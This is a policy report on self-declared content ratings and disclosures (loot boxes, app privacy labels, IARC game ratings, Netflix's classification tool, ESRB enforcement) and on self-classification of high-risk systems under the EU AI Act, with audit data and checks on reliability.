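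Since June 2026, developers have had more to gain from leaving loot boxes out of their declarations. PEGI had not previously tied loot boxes to an age rating, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026). Games with loot boxes now get a rating of at least PEGI 16, according to Greenberg Traurig's *PEGI Updates EU Video Game Age-Rating System* (2026). *Guns of Glory*, a strategy game with loot boxes and the label, had a PEGI rating of 7 in Xiao's study. If the developer of a similar new game declares its loot boxes, the game can no longer be rated below 16. The model predicts more omissions unless PEGI also catches more of them or raises its fines.

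### Industry rules and laws

Apple requires games with loot boxes to disclose the odds of each reward before purchase. Xiao and colleagues checked the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in the United Kingdom in June 2021 and found odds for only 64.0 percent of those with loot boxes. *Gaming the system* (Xiao, Henderson and colleagues, 2024) puts the figure at 95.6 percent among the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in China, where the law also requires disclosure.

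The comparison cannot isolate the effect of legal force, though that is the obvious explanation for the gap. Apple's rule applied in China too, so Chinese developers faced two requirements instead of one. The researchers also sampled the two countries at different times, and the games and companies were largely different. Loot boxes were more common in China, appearing in 91 of the top 100 games against 77 in the United Kingdom, so publishing the odds may have become standard practice there.

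Measurement error could also explain some of the gap. *8 Ball Pool* disclosed its odds both in the game and on its website, but they were so well hidden that two researchers each missed one of the disclosures. If the odds were better hidden in British games than in Chinese ones, the researchers would have counted too many British games as not disclosing them. They reasoned that odds they couldn't find would not have helped an ordinary player either.

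A heavy fine is an unlikely explanation. *Lex Loot Boxes* (Xiao, 2024) lists a Chinese fine of CN¥10,000 (about $1,400) for undisclosed odds, which is less than PEGI charged Activision Blizzard. Chinese developers may have thought they were more likely to be caught, or feared consequences beyond the fine. But they did not go much further than the law required. Only 5.5 percent of the Chinese games and one of the 75 British games showed the odds automatically on the purchase page.

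A second comparison comes from advertisements for games with loot boxes, which must disclose the loot boxes in both South Korea and the United Kingdom. In South Korea this is a legal duty, and breaking it can lead to fines and even prison. In the United Kingdom the Advertising Standards Authority enforces the requirement, mostly by publishing rulings. Preliminary results in *Still failing to disclose loot box presence* (Xiao, Deery and colleagues, 2025) showed disclosures in 56.6 percent of 106 South Korean advertisements and 10.5 percent of 618 British ones. Even in South Korea, nearly half the advertisements broke the law.

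The British figure had risen from 7 percent in 2023. Of the 65 advertisements that complied, 64 came from companies that the regulator or the press had already criticised. The criticism evidently made a difference, though it may have taught these companies about the rule as well as made them fear another ruling.

In 2022, the British government chose to let the video game industry regulate itself before considering legislation. The industry's trade body, Ukie, published loot box principles that took effect in July 2024. Xiao and Lund examined the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games before and after that date. Of the games with loot boxes, 23.5 percent disclosed them, and 8.6 percent gave the odds for every loot box the researchers found. None asked for a parent's consent before selling loot boxes to a player under 18. Xiao and Lund had sent Ukie and Apple evidence against particular games before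 the deadline, but all of those games were still breaking the rules months later.

Enforcement picked up in February 2026, when the Committee of Advertising Practice, which writes the United Kingdom's advertising rules, told publishers to disclose loot boxes prominently in their app store listings. Under the committee's *Enforcement Notice*, a phrase such as "Contains loot boxes" is enough, but readers should be able to see it without expanding the description. The standard store label, "Offers In-App Purchases", is not enough on its own. The regulator began monitoring listings on 26 May.

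Publishers have tried to shift some of the blame to the stores. Hutch Games, which makes *F1 Clash*, argued that the store's layout left no room for the disclosure in the visible part of the game's description. CMS's *ASA upholds complaints against Hutch Games over loot boxes and prize odds* reports that the regulator ruled against the company. PocketGamer.biz asked why the enforcement notice targeted publishers instead of Apple and Google, and a spokesperson replied that publishers are ultimately responsible for their own advertising (*UK's ASA issues enforcement notice on loot box transparency in ads*, 2026).

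In November, the regulator told Mobilegamer.biz, for *Fake mobile game ads* (2026), that it could refer companies that keep running misleading advertisements to Trading Standards, which enforces consumer law. It was talking about advertisements that show false gameplay, and it is unclear whether it would also refer companies over loot boxes.

On 4 December the government said that industry protections had not been fully effective, but it did not announce a law. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government steps up industry pressure on loot box protections* (2026) cites a survey in which 45 percent of children had spent money on loot boxes. Ukie has agreed to a plan that includes better age checks, clearer information and duties to monitor and report. It also pointed to existing protections, such as parental controls and PEGI's new ratings.

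Xiao led or co-wrote nearly all the research on loot-box disclosure described here, and his complaints prompted some of the British rulings. He has declared that he did paid consulting for the firm that managed the government's study. He registered the methods of his main studies in advance and published screenshots of the Google Play games, so others can check those findings, but few independent teams have repeated the work.

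### Why a missing label looks harmless

In theory, buyers can protect themselves by distrusting any seller that stays silent about its quality. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed how this could work. Suppose products vary evenly in quality from 0 to 100, and every seller can prove its score for free. If all the sellers stay silent, buyers assume an average score of 50, so every seller above 50 has a reason to reveal its score. Buyers then expect the remaining silent sellers to average 25, so those above 25 reveal theirs too. This continues until only the worst sellers have anything to gain from silence, so buyers can assume that any silent seller is among the worst.

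The boards offer no label for a game without loot boxes, so its developer leaves the space blank, as do developers that are exempt or have given a false answer. If there were such a label, one round of declarations would be enough, because developers without loot boxes would use it and everyone would assume that the rest had them.

The theory also holds only if buyers notice when a seller discloses nothing and know what it could have disclosed. On Google Play in 2023, Xiao had to click a small icon or open a separate window to see the label. In the British government's survey, a third of parents lacked a basic understanding of loot boxes. Buyers who have heard of the label may be reassured when it is missing, because they assume that someone enforces its use.

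The chance that an unlabelled game has loot boxes depends on how common loot boxes are. PEGI told Xiao that they appear in 2 to 3 percent of the console and PC games it rates. If 30 of 1,000 games have loot boxes and 71 percent of those lack the label, only about 2 percent of the unlabelled games have loot boxes. Of the top 100 iPhone games in 2021, 77 had loot boxes. If 71 percent of those had also lacked the label, about 55 of the 78 unlabelled games would have had loot boxes, so a parent who saw no label should have assumed the game had them.

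Xiao proposed that if a publisher did not answer a board's question about an older game within, say, a month, the board should add a notice that it could not determine whether the game had loot boxes. PEGI objected that many harmless games would end up with the notice and that parents would learn to ignore it.

### Privacy labels

App developers face a similar choice when they declare what data they collect. Apple has required privacy labels on new and updated apps since December 2020, and Google introduced its own version, the Data Safety section, in 2022. Apple does not verify the labels. Research by Garg and colleagues found that disclosing the collection of sensitive information reduces demand for an app, so an honest label can cost the developer money. *Honesty is the Best Policy* (Ali, Balash and colleagues, 2024) cites that result and compares the labels of 474,669 iPhone apps with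 the apps' privacy policies.

One study used a language model to read apps' privacy policies and compared the results with the apps' privacy labels. Among apps labelled "Data Not Collected", 97 percent had a policy indicating that they did collect data. Among paid apps, only 4 percent had a label declaring that they collected data linked to the user's identity, while the policies suggested that 76 percent did.

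These rates measure how often the label and the policy contradict each other, and the policy may be the one that is wrong. About 65 percent of the apps appeared to use a template for their policy, which may mention data the app never handles. A company also has reason to make its policy too broad, for protection in a dispute, and its label too narrow, because customers see it. The language model will also have misread some policies.

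Studies of the apps themselves found lower but still high rates. Ali and colleagues cite Kollnig and colleagues, who analysed 1,759 iPhone apps and found that 80 percent of those claiming to collect no data contained at least one tracking library, which is outside code that can report on users. This doesn't prove that the apps collected data, because an app can contain a library without using it. Another team compared the labels of 5,102 apps with the data the apps handled, and found that 67 percent failed to disclose their practices accurately. That study is the best evidence of the three because it doesn't depend on the wording of a policy.

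Google's labels have similar problems. *PrivPRISM* (2026) cites an analysis of nearly 5,000 Android apps in which 81 percent misrepresented their data practices. The newest study, *Disclosure Divergence* (2026), compares Google's labels with privacy policies and ranks the mismatches by how sensitive the data is. It notes that earlier research on Google's labels found both over-reporting and under-reporting. Developers who over-report lose customers without gaining anything, so financial self-interest cannot explain all the errors.

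Lack of knowledge probably explains more of the errors in app privacy labels than it does for loot boxes. A studio that sells loot boxes built the shop and set the odds, but an app developer may not know what data an outside library collects. Researchers who watched developers fill in Apple's form saw them misunderstand its terms and leave out third-party data use. *PrivPRISM* also points to Google's abstract definitions and a lack of tools for finding out what an app collects. Prototypes of better tools exist, including one by Gardner and colleagues that prompts developers while they write code that might need a label. But a developer that doesn't expect anyone to check its label has little reason to spend time on such a tool, especially if an accurate label would lose it customers.

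Many of these developers contradict themselves in public, because the app's store page shows the label and links to the policy. A developer trying to deceive would probably have made the two match. Ali and colleagues suggest that Apple automatically compare the label with the policy when a developer submits an app, and warn the developer about contradictions. This check would take little effort and catch careless developers, but it would miss a developer who left the same practice out of both documents.

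## How do ratings boards check declarations, and what do the checks catch?

A ratings board examines the developer's declaration for a game sold on disc before the game reaches the shops. Ratings on Google Play appear before any board has checked them, and most are never checked. In 2024–25, Australian officials checked about one in 85 of the decisions that the IARC questionnaire produced.

### Boxed games

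A publisher that wants an ESRB rating for a boxed game submits a questionnaire and a video, according to ESRB's *Ratings Process*. The questionnaire asks about content, such as violence and gambling, and about context, such as what the game rewards. The video has to show typical play and the most extreme scenes. The publisher must also disclose any material on the disc that players can't reach, if it could affect the rating. At least three trained raters watch the video and recommend a rating. The ESRB then confirms it, sometimes after comparing it with the ratings of similar games.

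A publisher that dislikes its game's rating can edit the game and submit it again. According to the trade site Game Developer, *The Punisher* first received an adults-only rating, and its makers toned down the torture scenes to get an M.

ESRB raters do not play a game before they rate it. ESRB's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that many games last 50 hours or more, that at least three people would have to play each of the hundreds of boxed games that arrive every year, and that no two players see quite the same thing. The ESRB decides how to judge the content but relies on the publisher to show it. If a publisher leaves a scene out of both the questionnaire and the video, the raters cannot detect the omission by comparing the two.

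PEGI's examiners do play the games. The law firm Taylor Wessing describes the procedure for boxed games. The developer declares the content and sends in video footage and a copy of the game. The Games Rating Authority, the British body that examines games for PEGI, checks the declaration against the footage and then examines the game itself. The developer receives its licence after four to ten working days.

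In TechRadar's *The secret world of video game age ratings and banning games*, the authority's director general says footage is not enough because developers sometimes "play their games really well, we'd rather they didn't". His examiners want to see what happens when the player's character dies or the player shoots a hostage. But they generally have the game for only about a day, so they cannot finish a long one.

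PEGI's 2026 rules will make a day's play less informative. According to Lewis Silkin's *PEGI announces major update to age rating criteria* (2026), publishers now have to submit more information about online features and monetisation, and a game with daily quests may get a higher rating if it penalises players who don't come back. An examiner who can see a pool of blood within minutes can hardly see in one day what a game does to a player who stays away for a week, so PEGI will depend more on what the publisher tells it about features like these.

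### Checks after release

The ESRB play-tests many boxed games once they are on sale, and it monitors public comments for signs that a publisher left something out. Boards examine online games with questionnaire ratings only by testing them after release.

During the Australian trial, an officer who played a game and reached a different rating reported the new rating through an IARC portal, which passed the correction to the developer and the store. The officer also compared the developer's answers with the game to see whether the developer or the rating software was at fault. The Classification Board's director made the final decision in the trial, but the Board has since delegated its power over IARC ratings to departmental staff it has trained, who can revoke a rating (cancel and replace it) themselves.

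Staff choose what to check partly from complaints, media coverage and content that worries the public. There were only five complaints in the year of the trial. Checks requested by developers will mostly correct ratings that are too high, because developers have little reason to request one when their game's rating is too low.

Boards can also pass corrections to one another through an IARC function called Global Overrides. Australia did not take part during the trial because, according to the Department of Communications and the Arts, its classification law made participation awkward. By 2024–25 it belonged to a monitoring programme that all the boards using the questionnaire run together. A check in Germany or Brazil may therefore lead to a correction for a game that Australian staff never open.

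### What Australia checked in 2024–25

The Classification Board's annual report (2025) has the most detailed public figures on these checks. Between July 2024 and June 2025, the IARC questionnaire made 394,619 decisions for Australia. Departmental staff checked 4,537 of them and the Board checked 84, or 1.2 percent in total. They revoked 3,841 decisions, 83 percent of those they checked. Of the revocations, 1,892 (49 percent) led to a higher rating, 300 (8 percent) led to a lower one, and 1,649 (43 percent) changed only the consumer advice.

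The upward corrections come to 0.5 percent of all the year's decisions. This is a minimum for the share of games with too low a rating, because nobody looked at the other 98.8 percent. How much the checks missed depends on the true share, which the Board does not know:

| If this share of games were under-rated | Under-rated games | Corrected upwards | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3,946 | 1,892 | 2,054 (52%) |
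| 5% | 19,731 | 1,892 | 17,839 (90%) |
| 10% | 39,462 | 1,892 | 37,570 (95%) |

The table assumes that all 1,892 corrections concerned ratings from the same year. If some concerned older ratings, the checks missed more of that year's wrong ratings than the table shows. Corrections from other boards could reduce the number missed.

The Board's staff were nevertheless good at choosing what to check. If 5 percent of games were under-rated, a random check of 4,621 games would have found about 231 of them. Staff found eight times as many by concentrating on risky content such as first-person shooters, blood and gore, and simulated gambling. The Board acknowledges that this approach changes more decisions than random selection would, but says it protects the public better. Staff also seem to have become more selective, since they made fewer checks in 2024–25 than in 2023–24 and changed a larger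 share of the decisions. In 2023–24 they made 5,326 checks and revoked 73 percent of the decisions.

Targeted checks can miss dishonest declarations if staff use developers' own answers to find risky games. A game with undeclared gore would get a low rating and might stay off the list of games to check. In 2024–25, just over half of all decisions (201,712) were for a G, the lowest rating. A dishonest declaration would most likely put a game in this group, alongside thousands of harmless puzzle games.

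The same annual report offers some evidence that developers will declare content even when it leads to a more restrictive rating. Since 22 September 2024, Australia has required an R 18+ rating for games with simulated gambling and at least an M for games that sell loot boxes. The number of R 18+ decisions from the questionnaire rose from 1,944 to 7,501 in a year. The gambling rule is the most likely cause, and if so, thousands of developers reported simulated gambling even though doing so restricted their games to adults. The number of developers who failed to report such content is unknown.

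### Why the Board now changes most ratings it checks

In the trial of 2015–16, the questionnaire's rating matched the Board's about 81 percent of the time. Nine years later, officials revoked 83 percent of the decisions they checked. The two figures measure different things, so they don't show that the questionnaire went from mostly right to mostly wrong.

The 81 percent figure excludes changes to consumer advice, while the 83 percent figure includes every decision in which staff changed the advice, even if they kept the rating. In the trial, the Board kept the rating in 81 percent of audits but changed the advice in about two thirds of those, or about 54 percent of all audits. Adding the 19 percent in which it changed the rating gives roughly 73 percent, the share of trial decisions that the Board would have revoked by the 2024–25 method of counting.

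In 2024–25, staff changed the rating in 2,192 of 4,621 checks, or 47 percent. They kept it in the other 2,429 but changed the advice in 1,649 of those, or 68 percent, almost the same share as in the trial. The remaining gap is therefore entirely in the ratings, which staff changed in 19 percent of the trial's checks and 47 percent of the later ones. The trial audited games at random, while the later checks covered games that staff had picked because they looked risky, so a large gap would be likely even if developers had not changed.

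A small group of checks in the annual report supports this reading. The Board itself checked 84 IARC decisions, and in 83 of these cases it issued a certificate for selling the game in physical form. These games apparently came to the Board because somebody wanted to sell them on disc, not because anyone suspected a mistake. The Board revoked 66 of the 84 decisions, or 79 percent, which is not far from the 73 percent expected from the trial for games chosen without suspicion. Games sold on disc are not typical of Google Play, though, and the Board does not say how many of the 66 revocations changed the rating.

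The direction of the corrections is harder to reconcile with the trial, in which developers mostly overstated their games' content. In 2024–25, staff raised six ratings for every one they lowered. They were looking for dangerous content, so they would naturally find more ratings that were too low than too high. Some developers may also have missed the new gambling and loot box rules. These explanations are enough to account for the reversal, so the six-to-one ratio does not show that developers have become less honest. But the trial's finding of widespread caution is ten years old, and Australia has published no later random audit of games to confirm it.

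### Netflix rates its own catalogue

Game developers answer a questionnaire perhaps once or twice a year and have no training in Australian standards. Netflix, by contrast, classifies more than a thousand titles a year for Australia with its own software, which turns data about a film's content into a rating. The government tested the software from December 2016 to May 2018, and Australian Classification's *Report on the Pilot of the Netflix Classification Tool* (2018) gives the results.

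In the first phase, which lasted until October 2017, trained assessors from the department watched 119 titles and recommended ratings to the Board. They had chosen 90 deliberately, mostly to test changes to the software, and 29 at random. Netflix received the results and kept adjusting the software until the company and the department agreed the software was ready for a final evaluation. The assessors then drew 127 titles at random from 473 that the software had recently rated.

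The Board agreed with 117 of the 127 ratings (92 percent). Of the other ten, Netflix had set five one level too high and five one level too low. The low ratings included an M for the drama series *Alias Grace*, which the Board raised to MA 15+, and a G for *A Holiday Engagement*, which it raised to PG. Given the sample size, the true share of low ratings could have been anywhere from about 1 to 9 percent.

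In the pilot, 93 percent of decisions were "broadly consistent" with the Board's. To count as broadly consistent, a decision had to give the same rating as the Board, or a rating one level higher if the case was borderline. Its consumer advice also had to come from an agreed list and refer to something in the film. A rating lower than the Board's never counted, even in a borderline case, because it would not protect viewers adequately.

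This definition treats ratings that are too high differently from ratings that are too low. That makes sense for a child protection scheme, but it also gives the software a higher pass rate than a plain count would. The assessors accepted all five high ratings as borderline, including an R 18+ for *La casa de papel*, which the Board rated MA 15+. Without that allowance, 113 decisions, or 89 percent, would have passed. The department had agreed the definition with Netflix, so the company had a say in the standard the government would judge it by.

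Across the whole pilot, the Board changed 147 of the 252 decisions that it and the assessors examined. In 104 cases it changed only the advice, often for reasons of style. For the film *Interrogation*, Netflix's software put "strong" before each of four kinds of content, while the Board preferred to use the word once and omit a separate mention of blood and gore. The department considered such changes unrelated to the quality of the decisions. Some of the advice-only revocations of games may be equally trivial, so the number of revocations is a poor measure of how often parents were misled.

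The Board changed 33 ratings in the first phase and ten in the second, although the assessors examined slightly more titles in the second. Netflix's adjustments probably explain much of the improvement, but the first phase also included many titles that the assessors had chosen in order to find problems.

Training is only part of the reason Netflix's 92 percent is better than the 81 percent for games. An assessor can watch a whole film, which is the same at every viewing and has no changing advertisements. Netflix also had nearly a year of detailed feedback on its decisions before the evaluation began, while most game developers never hear from an auditor.

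The British Board of Film Classification says its similar arrangement with Netflix reached its fifth anniversary in 2025. It says Amazon's Prime Video also moved to self-rating in the UK after a pilot.

### Film tools and trained classifiers

Australia has since approved tools from Spherex, a company that rates films for its clients, and Amazon. These are the results of the Board's checks in 2024–25, with the IARC questionnaire for comparison:

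| Tool | Decisions | Checked | Revoked | Rating raised | Rating lowered | Advice only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IARC (games) | 394,619 | 4,621 | 3,841 (83%) | 1,892 | 300 | 1,649 |
| Netflix | 2,237 | 46 | 32 (70%) | 2 | 8 | 22 |
| Spherex | 1,110 | 19 | 11 (58%) | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Amazon | 3,907 | 22 | 7 (32%) | 4 | 1 | 2 |

Amazon has the highest revocation rate, but games rank first if only ratings that were too low are counted. The Board raised the rating in 4 percent of its checks on Netflix, 11 percent on Spherex, 18 percent on Amazon and 41 percent on games. Even this comparison is shaky, because it rests on two to four raised ratings for each film tool, and the Board checks a film thoroughly only if it already suspects a mistake, or in response to a complaint, press coverage or worrying content.

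Companies can also use accredited classifiers, people whom the department accredits after they take a course and pass an exam. They watch or play the material and decide on the rating themselves, unless it is likely to be pornographic or to warrant a "Refused Classification". They made 2,958 decisions in 2024–25, up from 162 in 2023–24, largely because Warner Brothers Discovery needed ratings for the Australian launch of its streaming service HBO Max.

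The Board gave all 2,958 decisions a general check and 79 of them a thorough one. It revoked 49 of those 79, or 62 percent, changing the rating in 27 cases and only the advice in 22. The 27 wrong ratings are 0.9 percent of all the classifiers' decisions. As with games, this figure is a minimum, but it is more informative because the Board gave every decision at least a general check. The figure doesn't show how many of the 27 ratings were too low.

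Accredited classifiers have more protection than the owners of the tools. The Board must explain its grounds in writing and allow seven days for a reply before it revokes a classifier's decision. Broadcasters have even more protection, because a company may reuse a television channel's rating when it publishes a programme online or on disc, and the Board cannot revoke that rating. Companies used 1,299 such ratings in 2024–25, up from 21 the year before. Only a separate review board can reconsider these ratings, and it reviewed none.

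All these routes have moved work away from the Board, whose classification decisions fell by 57 percent in a year. The fees it brings in for the department fell by 42 percent, to about A$1.3 million, mainly because self-classification grew. A regulator funded partly by application fees will have less money for checking unless the companies that rate their own products pay for it. For games, the Australian government can recover reasonable costs from IARC.

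The Board does not want self-classification to become the default. In a May 2026 submission to the government, the Classification Board (2026) argued that companies should be able to choose between the Board, an accredited classifier and an approved tool. It supported wider use of tools in principle, provided somebody monitors the quality. Its *2026/27 Corporate Plan on a Page* lists "inconsistent industry self-classification" as a key risk. The Board has an obvious interest in remaining necessary, but its submission contains some evidence that the film industry still values an outside decision. The Board classified more than 80 percent of Australia's 20 highest-grossing cinema films of 2025.

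### Stores as raters in South Korea

South Korea gives responsibility for ratings to the stores. Under a system that took effect in 2017, the country's regulator, the Game Rating and Administration Committee, authorised companies such as Google, Apple and Sony to rate the games they sold. The companies could assign any rating except adults-only, which the committee kept for itself. The committee monitored their decisions and could have a rating changed.

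Under this division of labour, only the regulator can give a game the most serious rating, but somebody still has to notice that the game needs it. Nexon's role-playing game *Blue Archive* had a 15+ rating for almost a year. In autumn 2022, after many complaints about sexualised pictures of its characters, who are mostly schoolgirls, the committee told Nexon that the game should be adults-only. Nexon accepted that rating for the existing game and prepared an edited version for teenagers.

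Complaints brought *Blue Archive* to the regulator's attention, but the game was a hit with a large and divided audience. An obscure game with similar pictures might never have drawn a complaint. The number of complaints also depends on how well complainants organise. Many players thought the committee had given in to a campaign, and thousands signed a request for a public audit of its work.

In 2023, South Korea's Board of Audit and Inspection found that the committee had accepted an unfinished computer system for monitoring self-rated games and paid the contractor for it. The stores were rating hundreds of thousands of games a year at the time, far more than any staff could play.

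### When the ESRB catches a publisher

The ESRB has had a system of penalty points, fines and corrective actions since 2000. Its best-known case began with a modification called "Hot Coffee", which players could download to unlock a sex scene in *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas*. The game had been on sale since October 2004 with an M rating, for players aged 17 and over. On 8 July 2005 the ESRB (2005) began investigating whether the publisher had broken the rules on full disclosure.

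Twelve days later, the ESRB (2005) revoked the rating. It had found the explicit material, complete and unmodified, on the final discs of all three versions of the game, so the modification had only unlocked content that Rockstar Games had shipped. The ESRB changed the rating to Adults Only, and most large American retailers refused to stock games with that rating. Rockstar's parent company, Take-Two (2005), stopped manufacturing the existing version, began work on a new one and lowered its financial forecasts.

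Enforcement worked in this case, as the ESRB acted within two weeks of learning about the scene and the consequences were expensive. But the checks failed to detect the scene, which had been on the discs for about nine months when hobbyists found it by taking the software apart. Raters could not have seen it in the publisher's video, and a tester playing the game normally would not have reached it.

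The ESRB then tightened its rules on hidden content. In an email that Game Developer obtained, it told publishers that they had always had to disclose hidden extras and content that players could reach with cheat codes. The ESRB says it raised the maximum fine for leaving out relevant content to $1 million in 2006.

In May 2006, about six weeks after the release of *The Elder Scrolls IV: Oblivion*, the ESRB raised the game's rating from T, for teenagers, to M. The ESRB said the game showed blood and gore in more detail than it had considered in its original rating, and that the PC version contained a locked file that let players who installed a modification see topless female characters. Bethesda, which made the game, said its submission had been full and accurate, but it did not contest the new rating.

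The two issues in the *Oblivion* decision call for different remedies. Players could see the gore without hacking the game, so the dispute was about how well the submission had conveyed how strong it was. An examiner who played the game might have settled that before release. With the locked file, the issue was disclosure, as in *San Andreas*, and an examiner could have played for weeks without finding it. Bethesda may not have thought of an unused picture file as content.

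Boards rely on heavy penalties for boxed games because they cannot easily change a label once the game has been sold. According to Taylor Wessing, PEGI can order publishers to relabel or recall a game and can fine publishers that don't comply. For online games, the ESRB can promptly correct the displayed rating, which it calls an effective enforcement mechanism.

The correction protects future customers but does little to deter the developer. A publisher that conceals content on a disc risks a recall and a fine, whereas a developer that conceals it in an app usually risks only the rating that an honest answer would have produced. The developer keeps whatever it gains from the lower rating until a board finds the mistake. Since about one Australian decision in 85 is checked, that may be for as long as the game is on sale.

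## How do companies sort their own systems under the EU AI Act?

Under the EU AI Act, as on Google Play, a product can go on sale before any authority has looked at its classification. But under the Act, the provider has to read the legal text and apply it to its own system, without a questionnaire that turns its answers into a class.

### Two routes into the high-risk class

One route to being high-risk covers products that already fall under EU safety laws, such as lifts, toys and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product or a safety component of one, and those laws require a third-party assessment of the product.

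The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, changed the EU's definition of a safety component in July 2026. A component now counts if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The provider determines the intended purpose, and features that serve only convenience or efficiency do not count under the first test. The second test applies whatever purpose the provider intended. For example, an AI feature that predicts which floor a lift's passengers want is there for convenience, but it is a safety component if a fault in it could close the doors on somebody.

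A system can also count as high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III of the Act. The annex covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. It lists only specific uses within these areas. For example, it includes systems that score the creditworthiness of individuals, but not those that score companies from their balance sheets.

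Whether the list covers a system depends on the use the provider intends. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission explains that human involvement does not change that use, so a provider cannot avoid the high-risk class just by requiring a person to approve each result.

### Four ways out

A system on the list can still avoid the high-risk class. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the 2026 changes left this exemption intact. Under Article 6(3), a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The provider has to show that the system meets at least one of four conditions. The Commission's draft gives examples of what each condition allows:

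| Condition | Allowed | Not allowed |
|---|---|---|
| The system performs a narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" |
| It improves the result of finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a completed decision | Offering a substantially different solution |
| It detects patterns in past decisions, or deviations from them | Finding anomalies in a teacher's grading | Proposing a new assessment based on past decisions |
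| It prepares for an assessment | Giving an official the relevant legal provisions | Recommending an outcome in a particular case |

The Commission wants providers to interpret these conditions narrowly, because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. But it also says that a system meeting one of them needs no separate assessment of how much risk remains. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* argues instead that the provider has to assess the probability of significant harm. The Commission's approach is easier to apply, since a company usually knows more about the task its software performs than about how often the software will hurt someone. The provider still has to judge whether the task materially influences a decision.

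A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the four conditions. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability, health or performance at work. Predicting who will do well in a job is profiling, but sorting people by age or height may not be.

All four conditions concern what the system is "intended" to do, while the profiling exception applies if the system "performs" profiling. On that wording, a provider could not avoid the exception by describing its product carefully. The Commission's draft weakens this protection a little by telling providers to determine whether the system is intended to evaluate people.

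A provider also cannot avoid the high-risk classification by dividing one system into several parts that look harmless. If the parts together materially influence a decision about a person, the Commission treats them as a single high-risk system. It treats AI agents that work together the same way.

### A tool that sorts job applications

Suppose a software company sells hospitals a tool for handling applications for nursing jobs. The list covers AI systems for recruitment, including those that analyse and filter job applications. The tool's class therefore depends on what it does with the applications. This table adapts examples from the Commission's draft:

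| What the tool does | Result | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
| Schedules interviews | Exempt | It handles only logistics |
| Organises CVs in a searchable database | Exempt | It does not judge the applicants |
| Checks nursing licences against an official register | Exempt | It reports only "confirmed" or "not confirmed" |
| Scores applicants against the job description | High-risk | It evaluates people |
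| Searches online profiles and produces a shortlist | High-risk | It filters people |
| Looks for bias in past hiring, using anonymised data | Exempt | It examines finished decisions and assesses no individual |
| Looks for the same bias by evaluating individual recruiters | High-risk | It profiles the recruiters |
| Helps nurses tailor their own CVs | Not a listed use | The applicant controls it, outside the hiring process |

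The version that scores applicants is high-risk even if a recruiter can overrule every score. According to the Commission, a tool only has to appreciably influence the hiring decision, for example by putting some applicants at the top of the list.

Small changes to a product can move it between exempt and high-risk. A tool that writes a job description from a recruiter's list of required skills is exempt, because the recruiter has made the important choices. If the tool chooses the required skills itself, it is high-risk. The provider could add that feature in a routine update and would then have to reconsider the classification.

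The CV database and the shortlisting tool differ little in practice, since a recruiter might use either to find nurses with five years in intensive care. The Commission exempts the database on the grounds that it has no material impact on who gets selected. But if the software records a nurse's five years as two, she will not appear in the search results and the recruiter may never hear of her. The draft also justifies the exemption inconsistently, calling the work a narrow procedural task but citing the clause on preparatory tasks. A small software company could make the same mistake as the Commission's lawyers.

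### How much depends on the stated purpose

The same software can be high-risk or not depending on whom the provider sells it to. For example, a company might make a program that compares a CV with a job description and lists the missing qualifications. The program is high-risk if the company offers it to hospitals that want to decide whom to interview, but not if the company offers it to nurses who want to improve their applications.

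The provider cannot simply choose the more convenient description. The Act defines a system's intended purpose by what the provider states in its instructions, sales materials, public statements and technical documentation. If these materials present the system as broadly useful and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as intended, especially where they are feasible and foreseeable. A company that sells a general office assistant that can rank CVs would have to clearly exclude recruitment in all its materials or accept the high-risk class.

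This makes some false classifications easier to detect than a hidden scene in a video game, because an authority can compare the provider's written assessment with its advertisements without running the software. The authority will have more trouble finding out what a salesperson promised a hospital over the phone.

A customer may also ignore the stated purpose. If a hospital uses the program made for nurses to rank applicants, it changes the program's intended purpose. Under Article 25 of the Act, the hospital can then become the provider and take on the provider's duties. The original company would normally have to give the hospital technical information and assistance, but it is exempt if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

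### The written assessment and the public register

A provider that claims the exemption has to write down its reasoning before the system goes on sale. According to the Commission's draft, the assessment should describe:

- the system's intended purpose
- why the system falls under a listed use
- which of the four conditions applies, and why
- why the system does not perform profiling

The provider keeps this document and hands it over if an authority asks. Nobody has to approve it.

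The provider also has to register the system in an EU database. In November 2025 the Commission proposed abolishing this duty for exempted systems. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, kept it but shortened the form:

| | Original Act (2024) | Commission's proposal (2025) | Adopted text (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written assessment | Required | Required | Required |
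| Registration | Required | Abolished | Required |
| Condition claimed | In the register | Not registered | In the register |
| Summary of the reasons | In the register | Not registered | Removed from the register |
| Countries where the system is available | In the register | Not registered | Removed from the register |

In the recitals, the explanatory notes at the start of the law, the European Parliament and Council call registration crucial for market surveillance and public accountability. They describe the shorter form as more proportionate, but don't estimate how much work it saves. It probably saves little, because the provider has to write out its reasons for the assessment anyway.

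The two deletions make the register less useful to outsiders. A journalist or a hospital will see that a company claims its tool performs a narrow procedural task, but not the company's reasons for the claim. A Portuguese authority will not be able to tell from an entry whether the system is on sale in Portugal. The Commission encourages companies that buy AI systems to check the register, but they will have to ask the provider for its reasons.

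The register also leaves out systems that their providers believe are not on the list. These providers do not have to write an assessment either, so a company that wrongly decides its tool is not for recruitment leaves less of a record than one that wrongly claims the exemption.

### Who can check, and when

An authority can ask for the written assessment at any time. If it has sufficient reason to think that an exempted system is high-risk, Article 80 requires it to evaluate the classification. If it concludes that the system is high-risk, it orders the provider to comply with the high-risk rules by a set deadline. Authorities may also use the register to check exempted systems on their own initiative.

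The Act does not require a random audit, but the register could make one possible, since it should contain every system for which a provider has claimed the exemption.

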